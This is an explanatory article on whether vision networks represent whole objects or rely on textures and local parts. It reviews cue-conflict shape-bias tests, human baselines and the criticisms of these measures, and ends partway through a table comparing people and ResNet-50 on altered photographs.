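# Do vision models represent whole objects, or collections of parts and textures?

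## What vision models are, and what would count as representing a whole object

A vision model is a neural network that takes in the pixels of an image and computes an output, most often a label such as "wolf". The best models have matched people at labelling ordinary photographs since about 2017. A correct label doesn't show how the network arrived at it. The network might have an internal state that stands for the animal as a unit, with a head at one end and a tail at the other. Or it might add up separate pieces of evidence, such as a patch of grey fur and a pointed ear, and pick the label with the highest total.

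Take one photograph. A grey wolf stands side-on in the snow, and the head and shoulders of a second wolf show behind its back.

### From pixels to a label

To a computer, the photograph is a grid of numbers. At a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the grid has about 150,000 numbers. A network reduces these to a much shorter list, called an embedding, and then uses the embedding to compute one score for each possible label.

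A convolutional network (CNN) does this with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, often three pixels by three, which the network slides across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the results. A high sum means the filter's pattern, such as an edge, is present there. Each filter's sums form a map, and the next layer applies new filters to these maps, so its filters respond to combinations of edges over a slightly wider area. Later layers repeat the process over wider areas still. After the last layer, a standard CNN such as ResNet-50 averages each map over all positions. This produces 2,048 numbers, the embedding of the image, from which a final layer computes the label scores. Averaging discards position, so the embedding reflects the arrangement of the wolf's parts only if some earlier filter, with a wide enough view, has already responded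 to that arrangement.

The vision transformer (ViT) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) instead starts by cutting the image into square patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches for the wolf photograph. The network multiplies the pixels of each patch by a learned matrix to get that patch's embedding (768 numbers in the "Base" size), then adds a second learned list of numbers that marks the patch's position. It also adds one extra embedding, the class token, which belongs to no patch. The embeddings then pass through a series of layers, twelve in the Base size. In each layer, attention compares every embedding with every other and mixes into each one a weighted share of the rest, and then a small network processes each embedding separately. After the last layer, the network computes the label scores from the class token, which by then contains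 information from all over the image.

So a patch on the wolf's ear can draw on a patch from its muzzle in the very first layer, whereas a CNN needs many layers before any one filter spans both. But Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that a CNN has the two-dimensional neighbourhood built into every layer, while a ViT must learn that patch 15 lies directly under patch 1. When trained on 1.3 million images, their ViTs scored a few percentage points below CNNs of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or beat the CNNs. The design lets a ViT compare distant patches, but it doesn't guarantee that the ViT represents whole objects, because how it uses those comparisons depends on training.

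### Four kinds of training

Training adjusts a network's weights, step by step, to lower a number called the loss, which measures how badly the network does on a task. Four tasks recur in the research on this question.

The oldest training task is labelling. ImageNet, the usual dataset, has about 1.3 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The loss falls as the network gives the right category a higher probability, so any pattern that separates wolves from the other 999 categories will lower it. If fur and snow are enough, the task doesn't require the network to learn the animal's shape.

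Self-distillation trains a model without labels. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known version, DINO, which uses two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. Each photograph is cropped several times, into two large crops that typically cover more than half the picture each and several small ones. The student receives all the crops, and the teacher receives only the large ones. Training pushes the student's output for one crop towards the teacher's output for another. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's and keep at least 99.6% of their old values at each step. Two adjustments to the teacher's output stop both networks from producing the same output for every image.

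A small crop of the wolf's ear must therefore give the same output as a large crop of most of the wolf. Caron and colleagues say that this encourages "local-to-global" correspondences. The embedding of the ear has to carry information about the animal around it, but a network could also do well by going from an ear to "wolf-like thing" without regard to how the parts are arranged, so this training does not necessarily lead to representations of whole objects. DINO certainly produces outlines. In a DINO-trained ViT, the patches that the class token draws on most tend to cover the main object. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports an overlap of 45.9 out of 100 between these attention maps and hand-drawn object masks, compared with 27.3 for a ViT trained on labels.

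The third task is filling in gaps. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the masked autoencoder (MAE). The network receives a random quarter of the patches, 49 of the wolf's 196, and a small second network, the decoder, tries to predict the pixels of the other 147. The loss is the squared error on the missing patches. After training, researchers discard the decoder and keep the rest. Most patches are hidden because, if only a few were missing, the network could fill them in by extending the fur from neighbouring patches. Raising the hidden share towards 75% increased the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the frozen embeddings from 54.6% to 73.5%.

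He and colleagues go further and write that the model "makes sense of the gestalt of objects and scenes". Psychologists use "gestalt" to mean a form perceived as a whole. The paper's evidence is that the model produces plausible reconstructions, and it only hypothesizes that this is linked to learning useful representations. A network could fill in a convincing patch of flank between our two wolves without representing which wolf it belonged to.

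In image-text matching, a model learns which caption belongs to which image. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text and trained a model called CLIP, which has one network for images and one for text. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs, and the loss falls as each image's embedding moves closer to that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. To label a photograph, a user embeds the names of the candidate categories as text and picks the name closest to the image. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's training examples. But a caption like "wolves in the snow" seldom depends on how a wolf's legs attach to its body, so this training again encourages the model only indirectly to represent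 how parts are arranged.

The choice of training is largely separate from the choice of architecture. Radford and colleagues built CLIP in both CNN and ViT versions, and Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a ViT with 7 billion parameters by self-distillation and then used it to train smaller ViTs and CNNs. Training can matter a good deal even when the architecture is the same. The *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) found a 4.7-point spread among ViTs of one size at labelling the pixels of outdoor scenes, and attributed it to their earlier training alone. The four kinds of training have also begun to overlap. *TIPSv2* (2026), for example, adds together a CLIP loss, a DINO loss and a masked-patch loss. Some models fall outside the four kinds. *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral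 Structure* (2026) compares ready-made models that include DINOv2, MAE and a relative of CLIP, but also one trained on video and one trained to match images with hand movements.

### Texture, shape, parts and wholes

Texture is a surface pattern that repeats and stays recognisable in a small piece of the image, so a patch cut from the wolf's side still looks like fur. Local shape is the form of a small region, such as the pointed outline of one ear. Configuration, or global shape, is the arrangement of the parts relative to one another across the whole object, so no single patch contains it. In the wolf, the ears are above the eyes, the muzzle is in front, and the four legs are under a long back.

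Configuration can be coarse or fine. Face researchers distinguish the order of the features (eyes above nose) from the distances between them. Moving the wolf's ears to its belly breaks the order, while setting its eyes slightly further apart changes only a distance. A network might respond to one kind of change but not the other.

A part is a piece of the object with its own role, such as an ear, a leg or the muzzle. Patches are not parts, because the grid divides the image without regard to its content, and one patch may contain half an ear and some snow. The whole is the single thing that the ear, the leg and the muzzle all belong to.

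People often confuse whether a model uses shape or texture with whether it represents wholes or parts. These are different questions, because the outline of an ear is shape but is entirely local. In *Shape-selective processing in deep networks*, Jarvers and Neumann (2023) attribute much of the conflict in published results to this confusion. In some experiments, a network counts as using shape if it responds to corners and contours, while in others it must respond to the arrangement of the parts. They also note that local contours may be enough for recognition in easy conditions, since the distinctive outline of a cat's ears can be enough to identify it.

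Representing a category is different from representing an individual. "Wolf" is a category, and it applies equally to both animals in the photograph. A network could give that label with full confidence even if its internal activity were the same for one wolf as for two. To represent an individual, it must represent the wolf in front as distinct from the one behind. Appearance helps little, because both animals have the same fur and ears. They differ in where their boundaries run and in which one hides the other. The problem is harder across two photographs, because a wolf seen on Monday and a wolf seen on Tuesday may be one animal or two, and still pictures don't show the path between the sightings that could settle it.

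### The human baseline

Human vision is the usual standard of comparison, and two of the findings behind it come up again and again.

One concerns how children extend new words. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds an unfamiliar wooden object and told them "This is a dax." Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes it as blue, U-shaped and about two inches square. The researchers then showed the children other objects that matched it in shape, size or texture, and asked "Is this a dax?" about each. *Shape, Action, Symbolic Play, and Words* (Smith and Pereira, 2009) reports that the children accepted objects of the same shape, even one a hundred times the size, and rejected objects of a different shape.

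*Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias* (Abdelrahim and Frank, 2024), a meta-analysis of 71 studies, found a robust overall effect, though its size and its reach across cultures remain in dispute. Children seem to learn the bias, at least in part. Smith and Pereira describe an experiment in which 17-month-olds, normally too young to show the bias, spent seven weekly sessions playing with named objects grouped by shape. Afterwards they extended new names to objects of the same shape, and they learned new nouns faster at home. Comparisons with image classifiers often start from this bias because, in several experiments, networks trained on labels have classified objects by texture where people use shape. The dax test measures a preference between properties, so it doesn't show how a child represents the shape, including whether the child sees the U as a single form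 or as three strokes.

The other finding is that people recognize a facial feature better when they see it in the face they learned. In *Features and their configuration in face recognition* (Tanaka and Sengco, 1997), 24 students learned the names of six faces, some with the eyes close together and some with the eyes far apart. The students then chose between two versions of one feature, such as Bob's nose and somebody else's. They were right 65% of the time when they saw the feature alone, 72% when they saw it in the face with the eye spacing changed, and 77% when they saw it in the face as they had learned it. Both options in a pair had identical surroundings, so the rest of the face gave no direct clue to the answer. Changing the eye spacing made students worse at recognizing even the mouth, which had not moved (74% against 81%), although the drop for nose and mouth together was only marginally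 significant in this experiment. This suggests that people store a feature and its surroundings together.

This effect of configuration may not extend beyond faces. Tanaka and Sengco found no such effect for upside-down faces or houses. In *Parts and Wholes in Face Recognition*, Tanaka and Farah (1993) found that people recognise parts better inside the whole for normal faces, but not for scrambled faces, inverted faces or houses. Single features also matter in upright faces. In *Features are also important* (2000), people falsely recognised new faces that resembled the studied ones in their features about as often as new faces that resembled them in configuration. It would therefore be unfair to require a network to treat every object the way people treat upright faces.

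Grouping, by contrast, is general and starts early. *Gestalt relations and object perception* (Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues, 1993) reviews experiments in which four-month-old infants saw an object whose top and bottom moved together while a screen hid its middle. The infants' looking times suggested that they perceived one connected object, and did so just as strongly when the visible ends differed in colour and texture.

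### Five requirements

Accuracy on ordinary photographs cannot show whether a network does anything similar, because a photograph of a wolf contains the fur, the ears and the layout together. In *MindSet*, a set of 30 controlled tests taken from psychology, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of benchmarks that score models by how well they predict human responses. A model that relies on texture can predict a visual system that relies on shape, because the two vary together in natural images. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) borrow the example of a digital clock, which predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly but has none of the same workings. They propose changing one thing in the image at a time.

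Researchers have not settled on a definition of a whole-object representation. The five requirements below are a working list, chosen so that an experimenter can test each one separately.

1. **Recognition survives the loss of the usual texture.** Replace the wolf's fur with brickwork, or fill in its outline with black, and the network still answers "wolf".
2. **Recognition depends on the arrangement of the parts.** Keep the ears, muzzle and legs intact but attach them in the wrong places, and the network's answer changes, or at least its confidence falls.
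3. **The network groups the regions of one object and keeps two objects of a kind apart.** Its embeddings carry the information that the front wolf's ear and tail belong together, and that the other ear, a few patches away, belongs to a different wolf. Researchers call this object binding.
4. **The network represents parts as parts of that whole.** It has information about the ear as an ear, and as the ear of this particular wolf. An undivided impression of "wolf shape" would not do.
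5. **The model's output depends on this information.** Remove or scramble the internal activity that carries it, and the label, or whatever else the model produces, changes accordingly.

The fifth matters mostly because of the third and fourth, grouping and part structure. Both are internal, so a network could hold them in its middle layers and never use them. The first two concern the model's answers, so a network can't pass them without involving its output.

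Nothing forces the five to go together. The table sets out four imaginary networks, all of which would label the original photograph "wolf".

| Imaginary network | 1. Texture lost | 2. Arrangement | 3. Grouping | 4. Parts of a whole | 5. Output uses 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up patches of fur | fails | fails | fails | fails | nothing to use |
| Adds up outlines of ears, muzzles and legs, wherever they lie | passes | fails | fails | fails | nothing to use |
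| Compares the overall outline with a stored wolf outline | passes | passes | fails | fails | nothing to use |
| Sorts patches by animal in its middle layers, then labels from fur | fails | fails | passes | fails | fails |

The outline-matcher could be said to represent wholes because it responds to the full extent of the animal, but it does not represent parts and cannot tell one wolf from two. There is a stronger case that the network that sorts patches by animal represents individuals, but it would classify a fur rug as a wolf. A single yes-or-no test would cover only one of the five columns.

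Results from real networks split in the same way. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 25 ViTs, covering the four kinds of training above, by fitting a probe to each. A probe is a small classifier that reads the network's frozen embeddings, and these probes had to decide whether a patch belonged to the main object or the background. They were fitted on ordinary photographs, then tested on versions in which random textures or plain colours replaced the original textures. Most probes still worked well, some with no loss in performance, but performance dropped substantially for most of the networks trained on labels. This is good evidence that many ViTs can separate an object from its surroundings without its usual texture. It covers only half of the third requirement, because each photograph had a single dominant object and so the problem of the second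 wolf never arose. It also doesn't address the fifth, because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use.

Jarvers and Neumann's results suggest that a network may hold information about an object's global shape without using it to label the image. They compared networks' embeddings of photographs and of silhouettes whose local or global shape had been degraded. Plain CNNs, in which each layer feeds only the next, showed no sign of integrating shape across the whole object. Networks with shortcuts between layers, or with loops, were weakly selective for global shape in their middle layers but lost that selectivity by the layers that produce the label.

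## Setting shape against texture

The dax experiments made children choose between an object's shape and its other properties, and researchers can set up the same choice for a network. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) did so with shape and colour. The test compared the embedding of one object with the embeddings of two others, one of the same shape and one of the same colour. For Inception, a CNN trained on ImageNet labels, the shape match was closer in 68% of cases on one set of images and 97% on another. The paper called this proportion the network's shape bias. Later work kept the name but replaced colour with texture, and found that most CNNs relied more on texture than on shape.

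### The cue-conflict test

One way to test whether a network needs texture is to remove it. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested four CNNs on black silhouettes and on drawings that kept only the edges. The CNNs did much worse than people on both. They may have needed the missing texture, or they may have struggled because CNNs tend to do badly on any kind of picture that their training lacked. To separate these explanations, the researchers needed images with a natural-looking surface in which the shape matched one category and the texture matched another.

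They made such images by style transfer, which combines the content of one picture with the texture of another. The method runs both pictures through a trained CNN and takes the first picture's filter maps from a deep layer, which record what is where. It takes only how strongly pairs of filters respond together from the second picture, summed over the whole picture, which discards position. It then adjusts the pixels of a new image step by step until its filter maps match the first picture's and its paired filter responses match the second's. The best-known result is a cat with the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 gave this image a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

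The test uses 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle, cat and truck. The shapes come from 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten per category. The textures come from 48 other photographs, three per category. For an animal, the texture is usually a patch of skin or fur. A bottle has no such patch, so the researchers used photographs filled with many bottles. They replaced any source photograph that one of the four CNNs got wrong, to make sure that every network could recognize the original images.

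Geirhos and colleagues paired each of 16 shape categories with each of 16 texture categories and made five images for each of the 256 pairings, or 1,280 in all. In 16 pairings, the shape and texture come from the same category, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture, so those 80 images contain no conflict. Participants saw them, but the researchers excluded them from the analysis, which is why some papers describe the set as 1,280 images and others as 1,200.

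Ten people took the test. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds according to the paper's appendix (the main text gives 300), followed by visual noise to cut short further processing. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture and stated that there was no right or wrong answer. For the CNNs, the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet categories to the same 16.

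The score is a simple ratio:

shape bias = S / (S + T)

S is the number of images for which the answer matches the shape, and T the number for which it matches the texture. Suppose a network names the shape on 240 of the 1,200 images, the texture on 560 and something else on the other 400. Its shape bias is 240 / (240 + 560), or 30%. This calculation leaves out the 400 other answers. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises this weakness and the quality of the images.

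People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four CNNs scored 17.2% (VGG-16), 22.1% (ResNet-50), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 42.9% (AlexNet), so all of them preferred texture. The gap depends partly on how researchers create the conflict between shape and texture. When Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with textures instead of using style transfer, people still chose shape, but the CNNs' preference for texture was weaker.

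### What a preference can establish

The score measures whether a network's answer follows shape or texture when the two point to different categories. A network that scores 95% must have some information about the cat's form, and that information must usually outweigh the elephant skin. This is evidence for the first of the five requirements, recognition without the usual texture, but it is incomplete because a network could earn the same score while naming neither the shape's category nor the texture's on most of the images.

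The test gives hardly any evidence about arrangement, the second requirement. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that CNNs use local textures "instead of global object shapes", but their images don't separate global shape from local shape. Style transfer leaves the cat's ears, paws and tail where they were, so the imaginary network that adds up outlines of parts, wherever they lie, would score almost perfectly. The test doesn't address the other three requirements. Each shape source shows a single object, so the test can't show whether a network keeps two objects apart, and a one-word answer gives no information about parts or about the activity inside the network.

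A low shape-bias score is also easy to misread, because the network may still contain plenty of information about shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) fitted probes to frozen CNNs to identify either the shape category or the texture category of a cue-conflict image. Chance accuracy was 6.25%. Probes on AlexNet's convolutional layers identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%, although AlexNet's own answers favoured texture. In ResNet-50, shape accuracy was 66.2% just before the network averages each feature map over all positions, and lower just after. These texture-biased networks lost some of their shape information before producing a label.

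### Where the texture bias comes from

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks favor texture because they may be able to label the training photographs without learning shape. They had good evidence that small details are enough for labeling. A CNN whose filters never cover more than 9 by 9 pixels had the right ImageNet category among its top five answers 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

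The researchers then made a version of ImageNet in which every training photograph kept its label but took on the style of a painting, picked at random from a collection of 79,434. Texture now carried almost no information about the category. After training on these pictures, the CNN with the tiny window scored only 10.0% on them, while a ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. On the cue-conflict test, that ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs. The CNN design clearly doesn't force a network to prefer texture. It is harder to say how far the 81% reflects a general change, because the training pictures and the test images both come from style transfer. The researchers used two different algorithms to guard against this, but the network had still learned to ignore one kind of transferred texture before it was tested on another.

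Hermann and colleagues looked for causes in more ordinary features of training. They first checked that CNNs have no special difficulty with shape. Their cleanest test images were Navon figures, in which small copies of one letter form a large version of another, so "shape" and "texture" differ only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

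They then turned to cropping. Standard ImageNet training cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A piece of the wolf's flank has plenty of fur and no outline. When Hermann and colleagues took every crop from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They also went back to random crops and added changes to the images one after another, with these results:

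| Training of ResNet-50 (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the photograph | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
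| Changes to more of the images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Training for three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The number of answers that matched the shape more than tripled, so the score rose not only because of the loss of texture. Still, the final network named the shape on only 38.3% of the images, and the change lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.5 points.

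The training task mattered less. A ResNet-50 trained on labels scored 21.9% in this comparison, and one trained to tell how far a photograph had been rotated scored 32.3%. SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same photograph, reached 37.0%, but a network trained on labels with the same kinds of alterations scored 40.4%. SimCLR's higher score therefore seems to come from the alterations rather than from training without labels. Architecture also made little difference, at least in the one direct swap, where replacing convolution with a local form of attention gave 20.2%, against 23.2% for the matching CNN.

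Another approach is to change how activity passes through the network. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) describes CNNs that pass only the strongest responses at a layer, for example the top 5% or 20%, to the next. Networks trained this way leaned more towards shape and did better on stylised pictures. The researchers concluded from further tests that the positions of the strongest responses matter more than their exact values. This makes some sense, since these positions can trace out an object's form.

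### Scale and generative models

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) introduced ViT-22B, which was trained on about four billion images. One version had a shape bias of 87%, a record at the time. A much smaller ViT, trained on a larger version of ImageNet, scored 42%. The two models differ in both size and training data, so either or both could explain the gap.

A few months later, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) broke the record in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* by turning models that generate pictures from text into classifiers. One of these models, Imagen, produces pictures by removing noise in steps, guided by a description. To classify the cat with elephant skin, the researchers add noise to the image and have Imagen remove it using the description "A bad photo of a cat". They do the same for "elephant" and the other categories, at many levels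 of noise. They then choose the category with the smallest average squared difference between the cleaned-up image and the original.

Imagen's shape bias was 99%. Stable Diffusion, which also works by removing noise, reached 93%, and Parti, which generates images piece by piece, reached 92%. Individual people range from 92% to 99%, so all three models were within the human range. Jaini and colleagues suggested that working with noise might push a model towards the large-scale structure of an image. They found some support for this when training a ResNet-50 on noisy images raised its shape bias from 21% to 57%. A simpler explanation for Imagen's score is that the model shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) found in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that blurring alone can account for the score.

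*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) again found that generative models relied more on shape than traditional CNNs did, but the balance between shape and texture varied markedly between object categories. A model may rely on shape for one kind of object and texture for another, which a single average percentage doesn't show.

### Scores that change with the question

In Jaini and colleagues' comparison, CLIP, which takes its categories as text, scored 57% with the usual 80 phrasings for each category and 80% with just one phrasing. The image network was the same in both cases, so the difference came only from the wording of the categories.

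Wording matters even more in a vision-language model (VLM), which joins an image network, often CLIP's, to a large language model that can answer questions. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed VLMs the cue-conflict images and asked "Which option best describes the image?", with a lettered list of the 16 categories. Scores ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Most VLMs scored higher than CLIP's image network alone (roughly 60%), but well below people. Asking for a short description instead of a letter made little difference on average (63.9% against 61.6%).

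The researchers then tried to steer the answers by telling the models to identify the shape or the texture, and by having a language model search automatically for prompts that would shift the shape bias further. Prompting moved the shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, but hardly changed how often the answer matched either the shape or the texture. Requests for texture had more effect than requests for shape, probably because the models already favoured shape when asked a neutral question. Instructions can also steer people, within limits. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and name the texture, the participants' shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%.

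A VLM's score therefore depends on both the model and the question. The embeddings from the image network evidently carry both cues, and the language model selects one. In the VLMs whose confidence could be checked, the choice was nearly all or nothing. LLaVA-NeXT 7B put nearly all its confidence in a single answer, and its top two answers were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. The VLMs in this experiment, which included GPT-4V and an early Gemini, date from 2023 and 2024, so the range of scores may not hold for models from late 2026.

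*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that guiding image networks with language during training shifted them markedly from texture towards shape. The test used a new cue-conflict set made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, so the result isn't directly comparable with scores on the original 1,200 images.

### A training schedule modelled on infancy

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless world, and their vision takes years to mature. Networks normally train on sharp, full-colour photographs from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) asked whether this might explain part of the difference in shape bias between people and networks. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to degrade the training images,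 so that the network starts with a newborn's view and the images improve as training goes on.

The schedule changes three properties. Blur stands in for poor sharpness of vision. For an image 224 pixels wide, the formula in the paper gives a blur with a width of about 9 pixels at an acuity of 20/600, and about 0.3 pixels at the normal adult acuity of 20/20. Colour comes in gradually, as a mixture of a grey version of the image and the full-colour one. The treatment of contrast is less familiar. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine, each with its own strength. At every age the procedure deletes the patterns whose strength falls below a threshold:

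T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here P is the strength of the strongest pattern in the image, t is age in months, and C is human sensitivity to contrast at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant β sets the threshold at birth, and λ controls how quickly it falls. With β at 0.0001, one of the values the researchers tried, a newborn's image keeps only patterns at least about one ten-thousandth as strong as the strongest. As C approaches 1, the threshold approaches zero and the image keeps all its patterns.

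Lu and colleagues trained three versions of ResNet-50 that differ in the speed of simulated ageing and in contrast settings. With 1.5 million training photographs, the version tuned for shape had a shape bias of 90%, compared with 34% for ordinary training. A balanced version scored 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs, while the version tuned for accuracy scored 70% and gained two points. With 280,000 training photographs, the version tuned for shape reached 94%. Children between four and six average 88% on the same test.

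These appear to be the highest scores of 2025 and 2026 for a model tested on unblurred images. They were higher than those of all the other models in the comparison, including large VLMs. Wolff and colleagues' CLIP-type model, a far bigger network, scored 60% before they blurred its input. But Imagen had reached 99% two years earlier, so the paper's claim to the strongest reliance on shape reported to date is overstated.

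Earlier work on infant vision in networks had concentrated on blur, but in the control experiments blur alone raised the score only from 34% to 41%, and blur with colour raised it to 44%. Contrast alone raised it to 73%, and all three together to 85%. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so a gap of three points could easily be chance, though a gap of thirty is unlikely to be. The researchers suggest that the strong wave patterns carry an object's overall structure and the weak ones mostly texture, so a threshold on strength removes mostly texture and keeps the structure. The preference for shape was weaker when the same degraded images came in random order instead of from youngest to oldest.

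Besides the cue-conflict test, Lu and colleagues used IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene together form an abstract shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, and their own shape-tuned network did so in 36.2%. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images reached only 14.3% despite its high shape bias, and its embeddings grouped the pictures mainly by scene. The researchers conclude that a high score on the cue-conflict test doesn't necessarily mean that a network processes shape. Stylised training also fails to raise the Configural Shape Score, a later measure that keeps an object's pieces but changes their arrangement.

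Other researchers have become similarly careful about their claims. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 partly to imitate a second network that took its input from an event camera. This sensor registers only changes in brightness, so it picks up edges much better than flat surfaces. The ResNet-34 moved well towards the human range on the cue-conflict test, and its ImageNet accuracy dropped from 73.9% to 69.7%. They describe this as a shift of preference towards shape. They do not claim that the network relies less on texture, because a choice between two conflicting cues doesn't show how much each contributes when they agree, as they do in an ordinary photograph.

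## Measuring shape and texture separately

The cue-conflict test reduces a network's answers to a single ratio, and two very different networks can have the same ratio. Kim and colleagues imagine a network that names the shape on 8% of the images and the texture on 2%, which gives it a shape bias of 80%. A network that names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20% has the same shape bias, although the first network names neither on 90% of the images.

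In real networks too, shape bias can rise while recognition of both shape and texture gets worse. Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool by training it on images with small changes calculated to mislead it. The strongest training of this kind that Kim and colleagues examined gave a ResNet-50 a shape bias of 74%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. Yet when they tested shape and texture separately, this network did worse than the ordinary one on both. Similarly, when they reduced the precision of ResNets' stored numbers from 32 bits to as few as 2, the networks recognised both cues less well, but their shape bias went up.

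### Faults in the images and the scoring

Style transfer is meant to copy only texture from one picture onto another, but it also copies some shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, give the example of a boat with the "texture" of chairs, which includes pieces of chair outline. A network that classifies the image as a chair may be responding to the local shape in those pieces.

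"Shape" in these images is also narrower than the word suggests, because the images seem to convey local contours better than overall outlines. Kim and colleagues found that, across categories, networks' accuracy on the shape cue rose and fell with their accuracy on edge drawings but not with their accuracy on silhouettes.

The texture also covers the background, so it fills more of the image than the shape does. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) faded the background to white in steps. They compared embeddings, as in the early test of shape against colour, but used texture instead of colour. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, the shape match was closer only 2% of the time with the full background, and slightly more than half the time with a white one. ViTs reached 70% to 80%. The result held when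 the researchers moved the objects around, so overlapping pixels can't be the whole explanation. But a ResNet-50 with random weights, which had learned nothing about objects, also favoured shape.

Many of the cues are hard to make out, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images, the participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. The high human shape bias may therefore partly reflect textures that people couldn't identify. The answer screen may have raised the bias further, because its icons showed each category's outline. Burgert and colleagues suspect that this steered unsure participants towards shape. They used written names in their own study but didn't repeat the cue-conflict test with them, so the size of this effect is unknown.

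Networks could answer only with the 16 categories. If a network's first guess is "rabbit", which is not on this short list, and its second is "cat", its answer counts as "cat". For the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested, the right shape came first on 20% of the images with the short list and on 4% with the full one. The right texture came first on 30% and 21%, respectively. The short list is defensible because the human participants had the same 16 options, but it makes the networks look much better at recognising shape than they are.

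### Preference, sensitivity and reliance

People use "texture bias" to mean three different things. Preference, which shape bias measures, is which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict. Cue sensitivity is how well a network recognises objects from one cue alone. Cue reliance is how much accuracy it loses when one cue is missing from ordinary images.

Suppose a network recognises a wolf equally well from its fur alone or its outline alone. Its sensitivity to both cues is high, but its reliance on each is close to zero, because when either cue is removed from an ordinary photograph, the other is enough. The network might still classify a picture with a wolf's outline and an elephant's skin as "elephant" every time.

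The measures can also agree. Kihara and colleagues shifted a ResNet-34 towards shape on the cue-conflict test. They also tested it on photographs cut into smaller and smaller squares and shuffled. Its accuracy fell faster than the ordinary version's, which suggests that it relied more on shape.

### Removing one cue at a time

To measure how much models rely on different visual features, Burgert and colleagues took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories, and made four altered versions of each. For two versions, they cut the photograph into squares and shuffled them, using nine squares for the coarse shuffle and 36 for the fine one. For the third, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. In a photograph of a wolf in snow, this smooths the fur but mostly keeps the edge between the wolf and the snow. For the fourth,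 they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people saw images for 200 milliseconds each and, after each one, picked a category name or "not clear". Each person saw only one of the five versions of any photograph. The networks classified the same images, and a network's answer counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 50%. The table shows how much of their accuracy on the original photographs people and networks kept when the photographs were altered.

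| | Coarse shuffle | Fine shuffle | Texture filtered | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
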